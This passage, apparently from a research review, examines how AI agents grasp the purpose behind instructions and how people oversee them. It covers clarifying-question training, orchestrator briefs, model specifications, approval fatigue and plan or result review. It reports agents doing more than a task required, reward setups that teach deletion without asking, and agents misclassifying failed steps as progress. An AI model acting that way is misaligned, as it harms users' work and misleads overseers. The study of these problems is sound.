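| Brief and full history, with every mention of the purpose removed | C | D |

If S is the success rate in each condition, S(B) − S(A) is the effect of stating the purpose, and S(C) − S(A) is the effect of giving more context without the purpose. S(D) − S(C) would show whether stating the purpose still helps an agent that already has the history.

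The uninformative reason could be "because this server has been filling up for several weeks". It should match the real reason in both tone and length, because small wording changes can affect what agents do. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash always followed a firmly worded rule, but followed it only 34% of the time when the rule came with a small fine. With a large fine, it always complied.

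The tasks would also need pairs of purposes that call for opposite actions, such as tracing the old fault and keeping the promise about customer data. Otherwise, agents might just become more cautious when given a reason, and would get credit for understanding the purpose.

A purpose is harder to separate from the facts that come with it. A subagent given the purpose "to trace a fault that began 41 days ago" also learns that something important happened then. A further condition could therefore use a brief that includes the fault and its date without connecting them to the clean-up. If agents did just as well with the bare facts, a brief could leave out the purpose, as long as the orchestrator knew which facts the subagent would need.

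The experiment would have to be fairly large. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two conditions takes roughly 120 to 200 tasks, and says that repeating a few tasks many times is a poor substitute.

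## Training agents to ask about purpose and to write better briefs

Passing context down can't help if the context leaves out the purpose. If the engineer never mentions the investigation, the agent has to ask, and by default agents seldom do. Developers have tried to train agents to ask better questions and orchestrators to write better briefs.

### When a question is worth asking

In the log example, the agent should ask when the expected loss, *p* × *L*, exceeds the cost of asking, *k*. Dividing by *L* gives the probability above which a question is worthwhile:

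*p* > *k* / *L*.

If the loss would be 80 hours (4,800 minutes) and asking takes five minutes, the threshold is 5 ÷ 4,800, or about 0.1%. The agent should therefore ask even if it thinks there is only a one in 500 chance that somebody needs the logs. If a backup can be restored in half an hour, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ 30, or about 17%, and the agent can usually go ahead.

This rule assumes that asking always saves the logs and that not asking always loses them. Let *q* be the probability that logs somebody needs will survive if the agent asks, and *r* the probability that they will survive if it doesn't. The agent should then ask when

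*p* × (*q* − *r*) × *L* > *k*.

Suppose *p* is 5%, a good question, which would mention the release, would save the logs 90% of the time (*q*), and the agent has a 30% chance of finding the team's ticket about the fault without asking (*r*). The question is worth 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.3) × 80 = 2.4 hours. But if the agent only asks "Shall I go ahead?", the engineer will probably say yes, because they just gave that instruction. Then *q* is barely higher than *r*, and the question is worth almost nothing.

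Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning: they score many attempts at a task and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if the server has 50 GB free at the end and 0 otherwise. Deleting the logs immediately always scores 1. Asking first scores 1 only if the engineer replies in time, so a 95% reply rate gives an average of 0.95. The score ignores the damage to the investigation, which amounts to setting *L* to zero. The agent therefore learns to delete without asking, however likely it is that someone needs the logs.

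Such a reward can still teach an agent to ask for information it needs to finish the task, like which of four servers the engineer means, but it gives the agent no reason to ask what the space is for.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Chat models have a related problem, because developers commonly train them on ratings of single replies. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that this discourages models from asking questions, since a question doesn't yet answer the user's request.

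In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote one, but its function also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user didn't want. The researchers' own model first asked about such choices. A language model rated the finished-looking function as more helpful than the question. A test of correctness gave both replies zero, because one function was wrong and the other reply contained no function. The question scored much higher only when the researchers continued the conversation for two or three more turns and scored the result.

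Wu and colleagues train on scores of this last kind. A second language model plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation after each candidate reply. The reply's reward is the average, over the simulated continuations, of

task success − length penalty + interactivity rating.

Training a version of Meta's Llama with eight billion parameters raised its share of working solutions on programming problems from 9.3% to between 11.7% and 14.0%, depending on the training method. Telling the original model to ask questions raised the share to 11.0%.

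They also had 201 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with one of the models. People who used the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original, and 15.6% less than those who used the original with instructions to ask questions. One person complained that the model with those instructions "asked me the same questions over and over". These results are evidence that training can produce better questions than a standing instruction can, at least for writing tasks where a wrong guess does little damage.

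### Comparing a question with no question

A good result doesn't show that the agent's question helped. Suppose an agent booking travel has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. It could ask which airline the traveller prefers, then happen to book the right flight. A score for the whole conversation would make the question look useful, even though only a question about the arrival time could have helped.

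Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, deal with this by subtracting what the agent would have achieved anyway. (They are a different team from the one that built AM-Bench.) Their method, published in October, defines the value of a question as

*g*(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*).

Here *h* is the conversation so far and *z* is the piece of information the agent might ask for. *Q* is the average score if the agent asks for *z* and then continues, and *V* is the average score if it just continues. An agent that just continues can still ask questions later, so the difference between *Q* and *V* measures what this question adds.

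To estimate *g*, the training program first lists up to six pieces of information that seem to be missing. It picks one that looks valuable and another to broaden the evidence. It then runs the task five times from the same point, with the same hidden user goal. The agent asks about the first piece in two runs, asks about the second in one, and continues without an assigned question in the other two.

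Huang and colleagues use these runs to train two models, the agent and a much smaller controller. The agent learns from how far each run scored above or below the runs without the set question. The controller learns to predict *g*. When the system is in use, the controller asks the user the question with the highest predicted value, but only if that value is above zero.

The controller is updated repeatedly because the value of a question changes as the agent improves. For example, one task was to write a program that averages figures from a spreadsheet file, but the instructions didn't specify which column to use. The untrained agent always used the first column. In one run after training, it wrote a program that let the user name the column, so it had less need to ask which one to use.

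The main tests used the small model Qwen3-4B as the agent. Huang and colleagues compared CLEAT with 13 other methods on ten sets of tasks, and CLEAT had the highest average score on every set. The table shows some of the results. IN3 is a collection of vague and clear instructions. An agent judges an instruction correctly if it asks about a vague one or proceeds with a clear one.

| Method | Travel booking score | Correct judgements on IN3 | Missing details recovered on IN3 |
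|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.7 | 65.7% | 54.3% |
| Untrained model that estimates whether asking will help | 49.2 | 71.9% | 58.6% |
| Training on task scores alone | 42.3 | 66.1% | 53.7% |
| Training on example conversations | 50.5 | 77.5% | 63.2% |
| CollabLLM's method | Not reported | 67.9% | 56.4% |
| CLEAT | 63.7 | 83.95% | 67.6% |

Training on task scores alone made the agent much better at booking travel but hardly changed its judgement of when to ask. Using a larger model didn't help much either. An untrained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters judged 70.1% of the instructions correctly. We should treat the CollabLLM row cautiously because Huang and colleagues adapted that method themselves and used a fixed set of simulated conversations for training, whereas some versions of the original kept generating new ones.

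CLEAT asked a question on 85.6% of the vague instructions but recovered only about two-thirds of the missing details, weighted by importance. Recognising a vague instruction is evidently easier than finding out everything the user left out.

### What the score leaves out

CLEAT could teach an agent to protect the old logs, but only if the score depends on whether the agent keeps them. Suppose the promising question is whether anyone needs the logs from around the release. In the first row below, an attempt scores 1 only if it frees the space and keeps those logs.

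| What the score checks | Two runs without the question | Two runs with the question | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free space and the release logs | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| The same, but the agent ignores one answer | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Free space only | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the question makes no difference to the score, so the controller would learn that it is useless. Somebody has to include the investigation in the score before training starts. This is easy in a benchmark, where the designers know what they left out of the instruction, but much harder with real work, where the damage may appear weeks later in another team's project.

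Molinaro and colleagues suggest that developers could use their proposed record of goals to link feedback on separate tasks to the broader goal those tasks serve. Developers could then distinguish work that looks satisfactory by itself from work that advances the goal. Nobody has yet trained an agent this way, and it would be difficult to work out which of a hundred earlier steps caused a bad outcome.

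CLEAT is also limited by its list of possible questions. A model writes the list from a published prompt, which requests "specific missing pieces of information that would help complete the task", or the word "NONE" if nothing is missing. The engineer's instruction states how much space to free and which logs can go, so the list might well be empty. The controller would then have nothing to ask, and any question would have to come from the agent.

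Simulated users also make questions look more reliable than they are. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a language model that can see the user's hidden goal answers the questions. The engineer, by contrast, might not have heard yet what the colleague worked out that morning, and might truthfully reply that nobody has asked for the logs. The training also needs several runs from exactly the same point, which is simple in a simulation but impossible after an agent has deleted the only copy of a real log. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested CLEAT with real users or with goals that change.

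### Needless questions

An agent that asks more often will also ask more needless questions. CLEAT's 83.95% accuracy on IN3 is an average over vague and clear instructions. It did better than that on the vague ones, so it must have done worse on the clear ones, asking needlessly about at least 16% of them. Someone who gives such an agent 50 clear instructions a day would get about eight needless questions, which would take up 40 minutes at five minutes each.

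CollabLLM shows the same trade-off. Wu and colleagues tested their model on a separate set of questions, some of them ambiguous:

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

The trained model scored 36.6 percentage points higher than the original on ambiguous questions and 18.1 lower on clear ones, so it makes more correct choices overall only if at least a third of the questions are ambiguous. But counting correct choices gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, and in the log example one wastes five minutes and the other 80 hours. To judge whether an agent asks too much, developers should add up the harm its mistakes cause.

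Neither method measures very well how much an interruption disrupts the work. CLEAT subtracts a penalty for each question only if the benchmark sets one. Otherwise the controller asks whenever it predicts any benefit, as though *k* were zero, although questions use up a limited number of turns. CollabLLM penalizes length, measured by the tokens that users read and write, so a short question adds almost no penalty even if the job then waits three hours for the engineer to come out of a meeting.

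### Training an orchestrator to delegate

An orchestrator needs a different skill, because it may already know the purpose but fail to pass it on. Lan and colleagues trained a model to decide when to delegate, what to put in each brief and how to use the results. The model is part of SearchSwarm, a research system they introduced in June 2026.

They first wrote detailed instructions for the orchestrator. The orchestrator should delegate any search that will take many steps, and write each brief as if to a new collaborator. The brief should explain why the subtask matters and state what the orchestrator has established, what is still uncertain and which leads it has ruled out. Subagents must cite a source for every important conclusion, and the orchestrator must check anything that would change the direction of the research.

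Lan and colleagues then had existing models follow these instructions on many research questions and recorded everything the models did. In some runs they paired a strong orchestrator with weaker subagents, so that the orchestrator had to plan and check more carefully. They kept the runs that ended in a correct answer, removed those with faults such as invented citations, and trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate the rest.

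On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the model's score rose from 43.4 to 68.1. Before training, it never delegated, even with the full instructions and a tool for starting subagents.

Part of the gain came from better research in general. Without subagents, the trained model scored 53.3 on the Chinese version of the test, and the original scored 46.5. The trained model's score rose to 73.3 with subagents, which also let the system read far more than one context window can hold.

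In a separate test on 200 BrowseComp questions, the model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 in an ordinary research system, 50.0 when it could also start subagents, and 57.7 with the full set of instructions. Most of this improvement therefore came from the instructions as a whole. But they also made the model delegate more often, and Lan and colleagues didn't test their parts separately, so we don't know whether explaining the purpose in the brief made a difference.

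The paper's own example of a good brief suggests that the training may not have made much difference. The user wanted to identify an Australian motorway from seven clues, one of which was that its builders had earlier completed part of a railway. Three subagents suggested the same motorway. The orchestrator noticed that the groups of companies that built the road and the railway had only one member in common, and sent two more subagents to check. One brief asked which company had led each group and suggested five searches, but it did not mention the puzzle or explain why the leadership mattered.

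The subagent found the right answer anyway, since it only had to look up a fact. But this shows a weakness in choosing training runs by their final answers, because a run with the right answer counts as a good example even if the orchestrator left out the purpose. To teach orchestrators to explain the purpose, developers would need tasks that a subagent is likely to get wrong if it isn't told the purpose.

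The training seems to have worked better for teaching the orchestrator to use its subagents' results. On GAIA, a test of general research tasks, the trained orchestrator opened specific web pages more than twice as often as it searched for new ones. Lan and colleagues interpret this as the orchestrator following up its subagents' citations. This is encouraging because agents in other studies rarely checked what another agent told them.

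### What developers tell their models about purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish long documents on how their models should behave, and Anthropic uses its document in training. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says Claude should consider several things behind a request, and three of them resemble the distinctions in activity theory.

| What Claude should consider | Anthropic's example | In the log example |
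|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | Someone who wants an essay to flow better doesn't want it rewritten | 50 GB of free space |
| Final goals | Someone who reports one bug wants the whole program to work | Tracing the address fault |
| Background desiderata, or unstated standards | The user expects Claude to keep to the same programming language | Leaving other programs running |

If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, an agent that noticed the release date on the old logs should mention it before deleting them. Askell and colleagues also warn Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity". The engineer's instruction isn't ambiguous in the ordinary sense, so this advice alone might not lead the agent to ask.

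The guidance on subagents could make a question even less likely. When Claude acts as an orchestrator, its subagents should treat it as they would a user or an operator (a business that builds a product on Claude). Claude should generally follow an operator's unexplained instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate reason, as a new employee would, but with more caution when the instructions could do more harm. Clearing old logs is an ordinary request with an obvious reason, so a subagent would probably do it. Askell and colleagues have good reason for this rule, because an assistant that demanded an explanation for everything would be tiresome, but it leaves the orchestrator responsible for mentioning the investigation.

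OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose previous version (OpenAI, 2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask questions as appropriate. This is close to the calculation for the old logs, but without numbers. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on using conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what people want.

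General advice like this is hard to disagree with, and its effect depends on what models learn to do in difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show what OpenAI wants when considerations conflict. A more instructive example would be a clean-up task whose purpose could be either to help an investigation or to keep a promise to delete customer data.

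These documents describe what the companies want, and both companies admit that their models may fall short. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. To find out whether the passages on intent change a model's behaviour, researchers would have to train the same model with and without them, then compare how often each version asks about a job like the log clean-up.

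## Human oversight arranged by activity, action and operation

People will still check what agents do, however well developers train their models to ask questions. They can check the plan before the agent starts, approve each step, or review the result. The engineer with the full log server could notice the problem at any of these points, but what the agent showed would look fine each time.

### What the engineer would see

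| When the engineer checks | What the agent shows | What the engineer can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | A plan to find logs older than 30 days, delete them and measure the disk | The plan follows the instruction |
| At the deletion | A one-line command that deletes files by age | The command follows the plan |
| Afterwards | A report that it deleted 212 files and freed 60 GB | The disk has at least 50 GB more space |

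Each check compares the agent's work with the instruction or with its earlier work. The deletion passes all of them because it conflicts only with the investigation, which appears nowhere on the screen. The engineer has to remember the investigation and connect it to the deletion. The command helps little because "older than 30 days" only repeats the engineer's own words. A list of the files' dates, with a note that no other copies exist, would be more likely to remind the engineer of the release 41 days ago.

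Few approval prompts include such details. According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handle files and found that users' review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script.

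*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a good approver has to track the agent's plan, goals, current state and earlier actions, and that current interfaces don't support this. A better interface could display all of that, but it would still show only the agent's work, which the engineer needs to compare with the team's.

### Three views of the same run

Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used activity theory's three levels to build DiLLS, a debugging tool. They had interviewed eight developers of multi-agent systems, who complained of reading long logs to work out what the agents had been trying to do. DiLLS sorts those logs into three linked views.

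| View | What it shows | In a run that has to read an online article |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Each plan the agents tried, why it got stuck, and the status and progress of its actions | The first plan stalled at reading the article, so the agents made a second |
| Action | The operations within one action, with their type and result | The web agent found the page but couldn't read the table |
| Operation | The full log | The web address and the text the agent retrieved |

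The tool works with systems in which an orchestrator makes a plan and assigns the work. Each step of the plan counts as an action, and each job the orchestrator gives another agent counts as an operation. Because the plan determines where one action ends and the next begins, there is no need to decide what an agent is "attending" to.

Logs often don't record why a plan failed or whether a step made progress. Sheng and colleagues obtain this information by using structured prompts to have the agents assess their own progress and explain changes of plan. A language model summarises the operations afterwards. The researchers adapted the prompts from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with an orchestrator and four specialised agents.

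The answers are sometimes wrong. One developer noticed that the agents had found an article's address, failed to read the article, made a new plan, found the same address and failed again. The agents had classified the second attempt as progress. DiLLS displayed this assessment, which made the mistake easier to spot, but a less attentive developer might have believed it.

### The study with 12 developers

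Sheng and colleagues tested DiLLS using four questions that Magentic-One had answered incorrectly. Each of 12 developers diagnosed one case with DiLLS and another with an ordinary chronological log, and had 20 minutes for each.

| | Chronological log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found per developer | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence in the findings, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures that all three developers on a case found | 20% | 58% |

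Most of the gain came from two kinds of failure. In problematic planning, the agents make a plan that can't answer the question or revise a plan badly. In action skipping, they leave out a step of the plan or start the next one too early. Developers can detect these failures only by comparing the plan with what happened later, which took constant scrolling in the log. The gain was smaller for badly assigned operations and for operations that an agent failed to complete, which are easier to find in a log.

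These results suggest that the levels are a good way to organise a log. But Sheng and colleagues had no list of the true failures, so they couldn't check whether the additional findings were correct. Instead, they asked the developers to give evidence for each one. The developers may have agreed more closely because they were right more often, or because the tool directed them all to the same places. Either could also explain their higher confidence. Nobody repaired the system to see whether the diagnosis was useful, and four cases are too few to show how well the result would hold for other work.

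The developers also knew from the start that the final answer was wrong. DiLLS helped them explain that failure, whereas the engineer in the log example would first have to discover that something had failed.

### Whose activity the tool shows

In DiLLS, the activity is the agents' effort to answer the user's query. Leontiev would call an answer to the query a goal and look for the motive behind it. Sheng and colleagues come closer to his meaning when they explain the three levels using the example of a volunteer event whose purpose is to help a local community. But none of the three views in DiLLS includes such a purpose.

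This made no difference in their study. One of the questions was what an acronym in a government glossary stands for, given that the acronym is also the name of a New Testament book. The question came from a benchmark, and nobody needed the answer for anything else.

For the log server, the Activity View would show one plan with three completed actions and no warnings, so a developer would have little reason to look further. The display would be the same whatever the clean-up was for. DiLLS can show that agents failed to do what the user asked, but not that carrying out the request harmed the user's work.

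A developer could add the purpose by hand, or take it from a record such as the goal layer, and have the tool prompt the agents to explain how each action serves it. Sheng and colleagues haven't tried this. They acknowledge that activity theory also covers communities, rules and contradictions, which their tool leaves out. In the log example, the investigators are part of the community that the tool omits.

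### Checking the plan first

A plan is shorter than a list of commands, and people see it while they can still change it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much this helps. In the study, 248 people did six everyday tasks with an agent. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, in a simulation. The table shows the percentage of correct results for three of the tasks and all six together.

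| Task | No involvement | Checked each action | Edited the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The overall averages don't differ significantly, because involvement helped with some tasks and hurt others. The currency plan combined two transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. People could prevent this by splitting the step, but most didn't. The alarm plan was already correct, and people's edits made it worse. The trip plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, and people could correct this only during execution.

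He et al. also asked people whether they trusted each plan. About half the time, people correctly trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one, whether or not they could edit it. Three of the six initial plans were flawed, and between 3% and 21% of the people who could not edit them distrusted them. The rest seem to have been convinced because the plans were neatly organised and covered most of the request. Editing increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and it lowered people's confidence in the plan.

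One of the tasks may contain an activity-level failure that the scores don't reflect. A traveller mentions an important meeting next Wednesday, then asks for a flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and a return flight tomorrow night. The traveller will miss the meeting unless tomorrow is that Wednesday or the flights are for something else, so a human travel agent would have asked about the date. He et al. rated the agent's plan as perfect, and the agent got the bookings "right" 98% of the time without any human involvement.

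### Editable plans and the questions before them

Newer tools make the plan a document that the person and the agent share. In *Cocoa*, by Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), researchers and an agent plan a few steps, carry them out and then return to the plan. This fits with how people use plans, which Suchman and Bardram both observed them adjusting as they work.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) measured how a shared plan affected 24 people making spreadsheets in Microsoft Excel. Each person did one task with an agent that started work immediately and another with an agent that first asked questions and then proposed a plan of up to seven short steps. Both agents used the same model.

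| Average per task | Starts immediately | Asks and plans first |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 8.8 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Messages from the user | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Of these, messages to refine the spreadsheet | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Text the model generated | 17,000 tokens | 11,000 tokens |

The finished spreadsheets were similar, but people preferred the agent that planned. Only 10 of the 24 asked for any change to the plan, and only two edited it directly, though 14 said they liked being able to.

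The questions seem to have been more effective than the plan at drawing out requirements. People answered 88 of the 99 questions, and 44% of the requirements they expressed came in those answers, while fewer than a tenth came in response to the plan. A question points people to a missing requirement that they would have to think of themselves when reading a reasonable plan. An agent on the log server would do better to ask whether anyone still needs the old logs than to present the deletion as the second of three steps.

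Kumar and colleagues tested tasks like household budgets, where the user knows the purpose and can see at once whether the result is useful. Planning might matter more when mistakes are harder to see or undo. The participants were also new to such tools, and their introduction to the planning agent included a demonstration of its features.

### Approving every step

Companies have more data on step-by-step approval than on any other kind of check, because until recently many programming agents asked before running each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests and rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. A rejected plan may only need a small change, and most commands are harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that people check plans more carefully than commands.

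Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. While they were working on a coding task, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session about 17% did, but after 50 or more earlier requests the figure was about 5%. (No dangerous command actually ran.)

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care when they could lose something. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, since it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline within a session fits what *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three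 said they read such requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

The planted commands were visibly dangerous. Deleting the old logs looks harmless and matches what the engineer asked for, so people would presumably catch it even less often.

The automated check might not catch the log deletion either. It is designed to stop irreversible, destructive actions, but it also considers whether an action matches what the user intended, and the engineer had explicitly allowed this one. In Anthropic's data from real use, among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures count only harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, so they would exclude the log deletion.

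Permissions are generally a poor fit for this problem because they determine which files and commands an agent may use, but not for what purpose. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described a related problem, in which agents stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required.

### Reviewing the finished work

Reviewing the result lets people judge the work as a whole without watching the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three small experiments with 12 people each. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and keeps a record of its steps and screenshots.

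In the first experiment, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three people noticed. Washington state residents pay a different price from other visitors, and two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state.

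In the second experiment, the researchers made three kinds of summary and asked people whether the agent's answer was correct. The table shows how often people recognized wrong answers as wrong.

| Summary | What it shows | Correct judgements of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps in order | 39% |
| Citation | The answer in prose, with links to evidence | 52% |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% |

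People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart presented that process most clearly, and people who used it did worst. The three summaries came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. People took longest with the specification.

The final experiment tested an improved interface based on the specification. People found errors about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster than with the original record, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right.

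Several participants in the first experiment also changed their minds about what counted as a good result when they saw what the agent had found. This is one reason Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect human review to remain useful as models improve.

A reviewer who compares the result with the instruction can also miss an error in the instruction. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) included two such errors among its four review tasks. In one, the prompt didn't tell the agent to put non-fiction books on a separate sheet. Such a prompt makes wrong work look correct, as did the engineer's permission to delete old logs. Generic tests don't solve this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran routine checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific problem. Measuring the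 free space on the log server is also a routine check.

A later review can reveal that the deletion was a mistake, but it can't bring back the only copy of the logs.

### What people choose to hand over

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) found no sign that people keep the risky steps for themselves, which would reduce the supervision agents need. They had 73 students complete 16 tasks in a system for managing a website's posts and users. One group used only the ordinary pages, another could also ask an AI assistant to do things, and a third had the assistant and instructions to rely on it as much as possible.

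| Kind of task | Messages to the assistant per task |
|---|---|
| Read information | 0.39 |
| Delete something | 0.39 |
| Create something | 0.35 |
| Update something | 0.25 |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. People asked the assistant to delete things about as often as they asked it to look things up, even though deletion was the most destructive operation. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in how much people used the assistant, and even in the group instructed to rely on it, some people rarely did.

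People who were told to rely on the assistant clicked 5.7 times per task, compared with 10.0 for those without it, but took about as long.

The students had little to lose by deleting a post in a test system, and they might be more careful with their employer's data. The number of messages is also a rough measure, because someone who writes one careful message about a deletion and checks the result gets the same count as someone who makes a careless request. Dizon and colleagues point out both the narrow sample and the crude measure. Even so, they reasonably advise designers to build previews, confirmations and a way to undo changes into the assistant rather than rely on users to hold back.

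### Matching the check to the level

One response is to ask people to approve fewer things and to choose those things by level. Software can handle most operations. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic figures showing that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can work freely, cut permission requests by 84%. But if the sandbox included the log folder, the agent could still delete the logs without asking.

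For an action with lasting effects, the agent should describe what will change and whether anyone can reverse it. Unless the company has promised to erase the data, the system could also keep deleted files for a week, which would save the investigators' evidence.

At the activity level, a person needs to see what the agent is taking for granted. People in the second experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues liked the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. On the log server, the agent could write, "I assume nobody needs the logs from before last month's release." The engineer could dispute that sentence much more easily than a command. However, the agent has to recognise that it is making an assumption before it can list it. So far, no experiment has given reviewers a purpose that conflicts with the instruction and measured whether such a list helps them notice the conflict.

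The best person to ask may not be the one who gave the instruction. If the engineer hasn't yet heard about the release, no view of the agent's work will show them the problem. A notice sent to all log server users an hour before the deletion would reach the colleague who traced the fault that morning.
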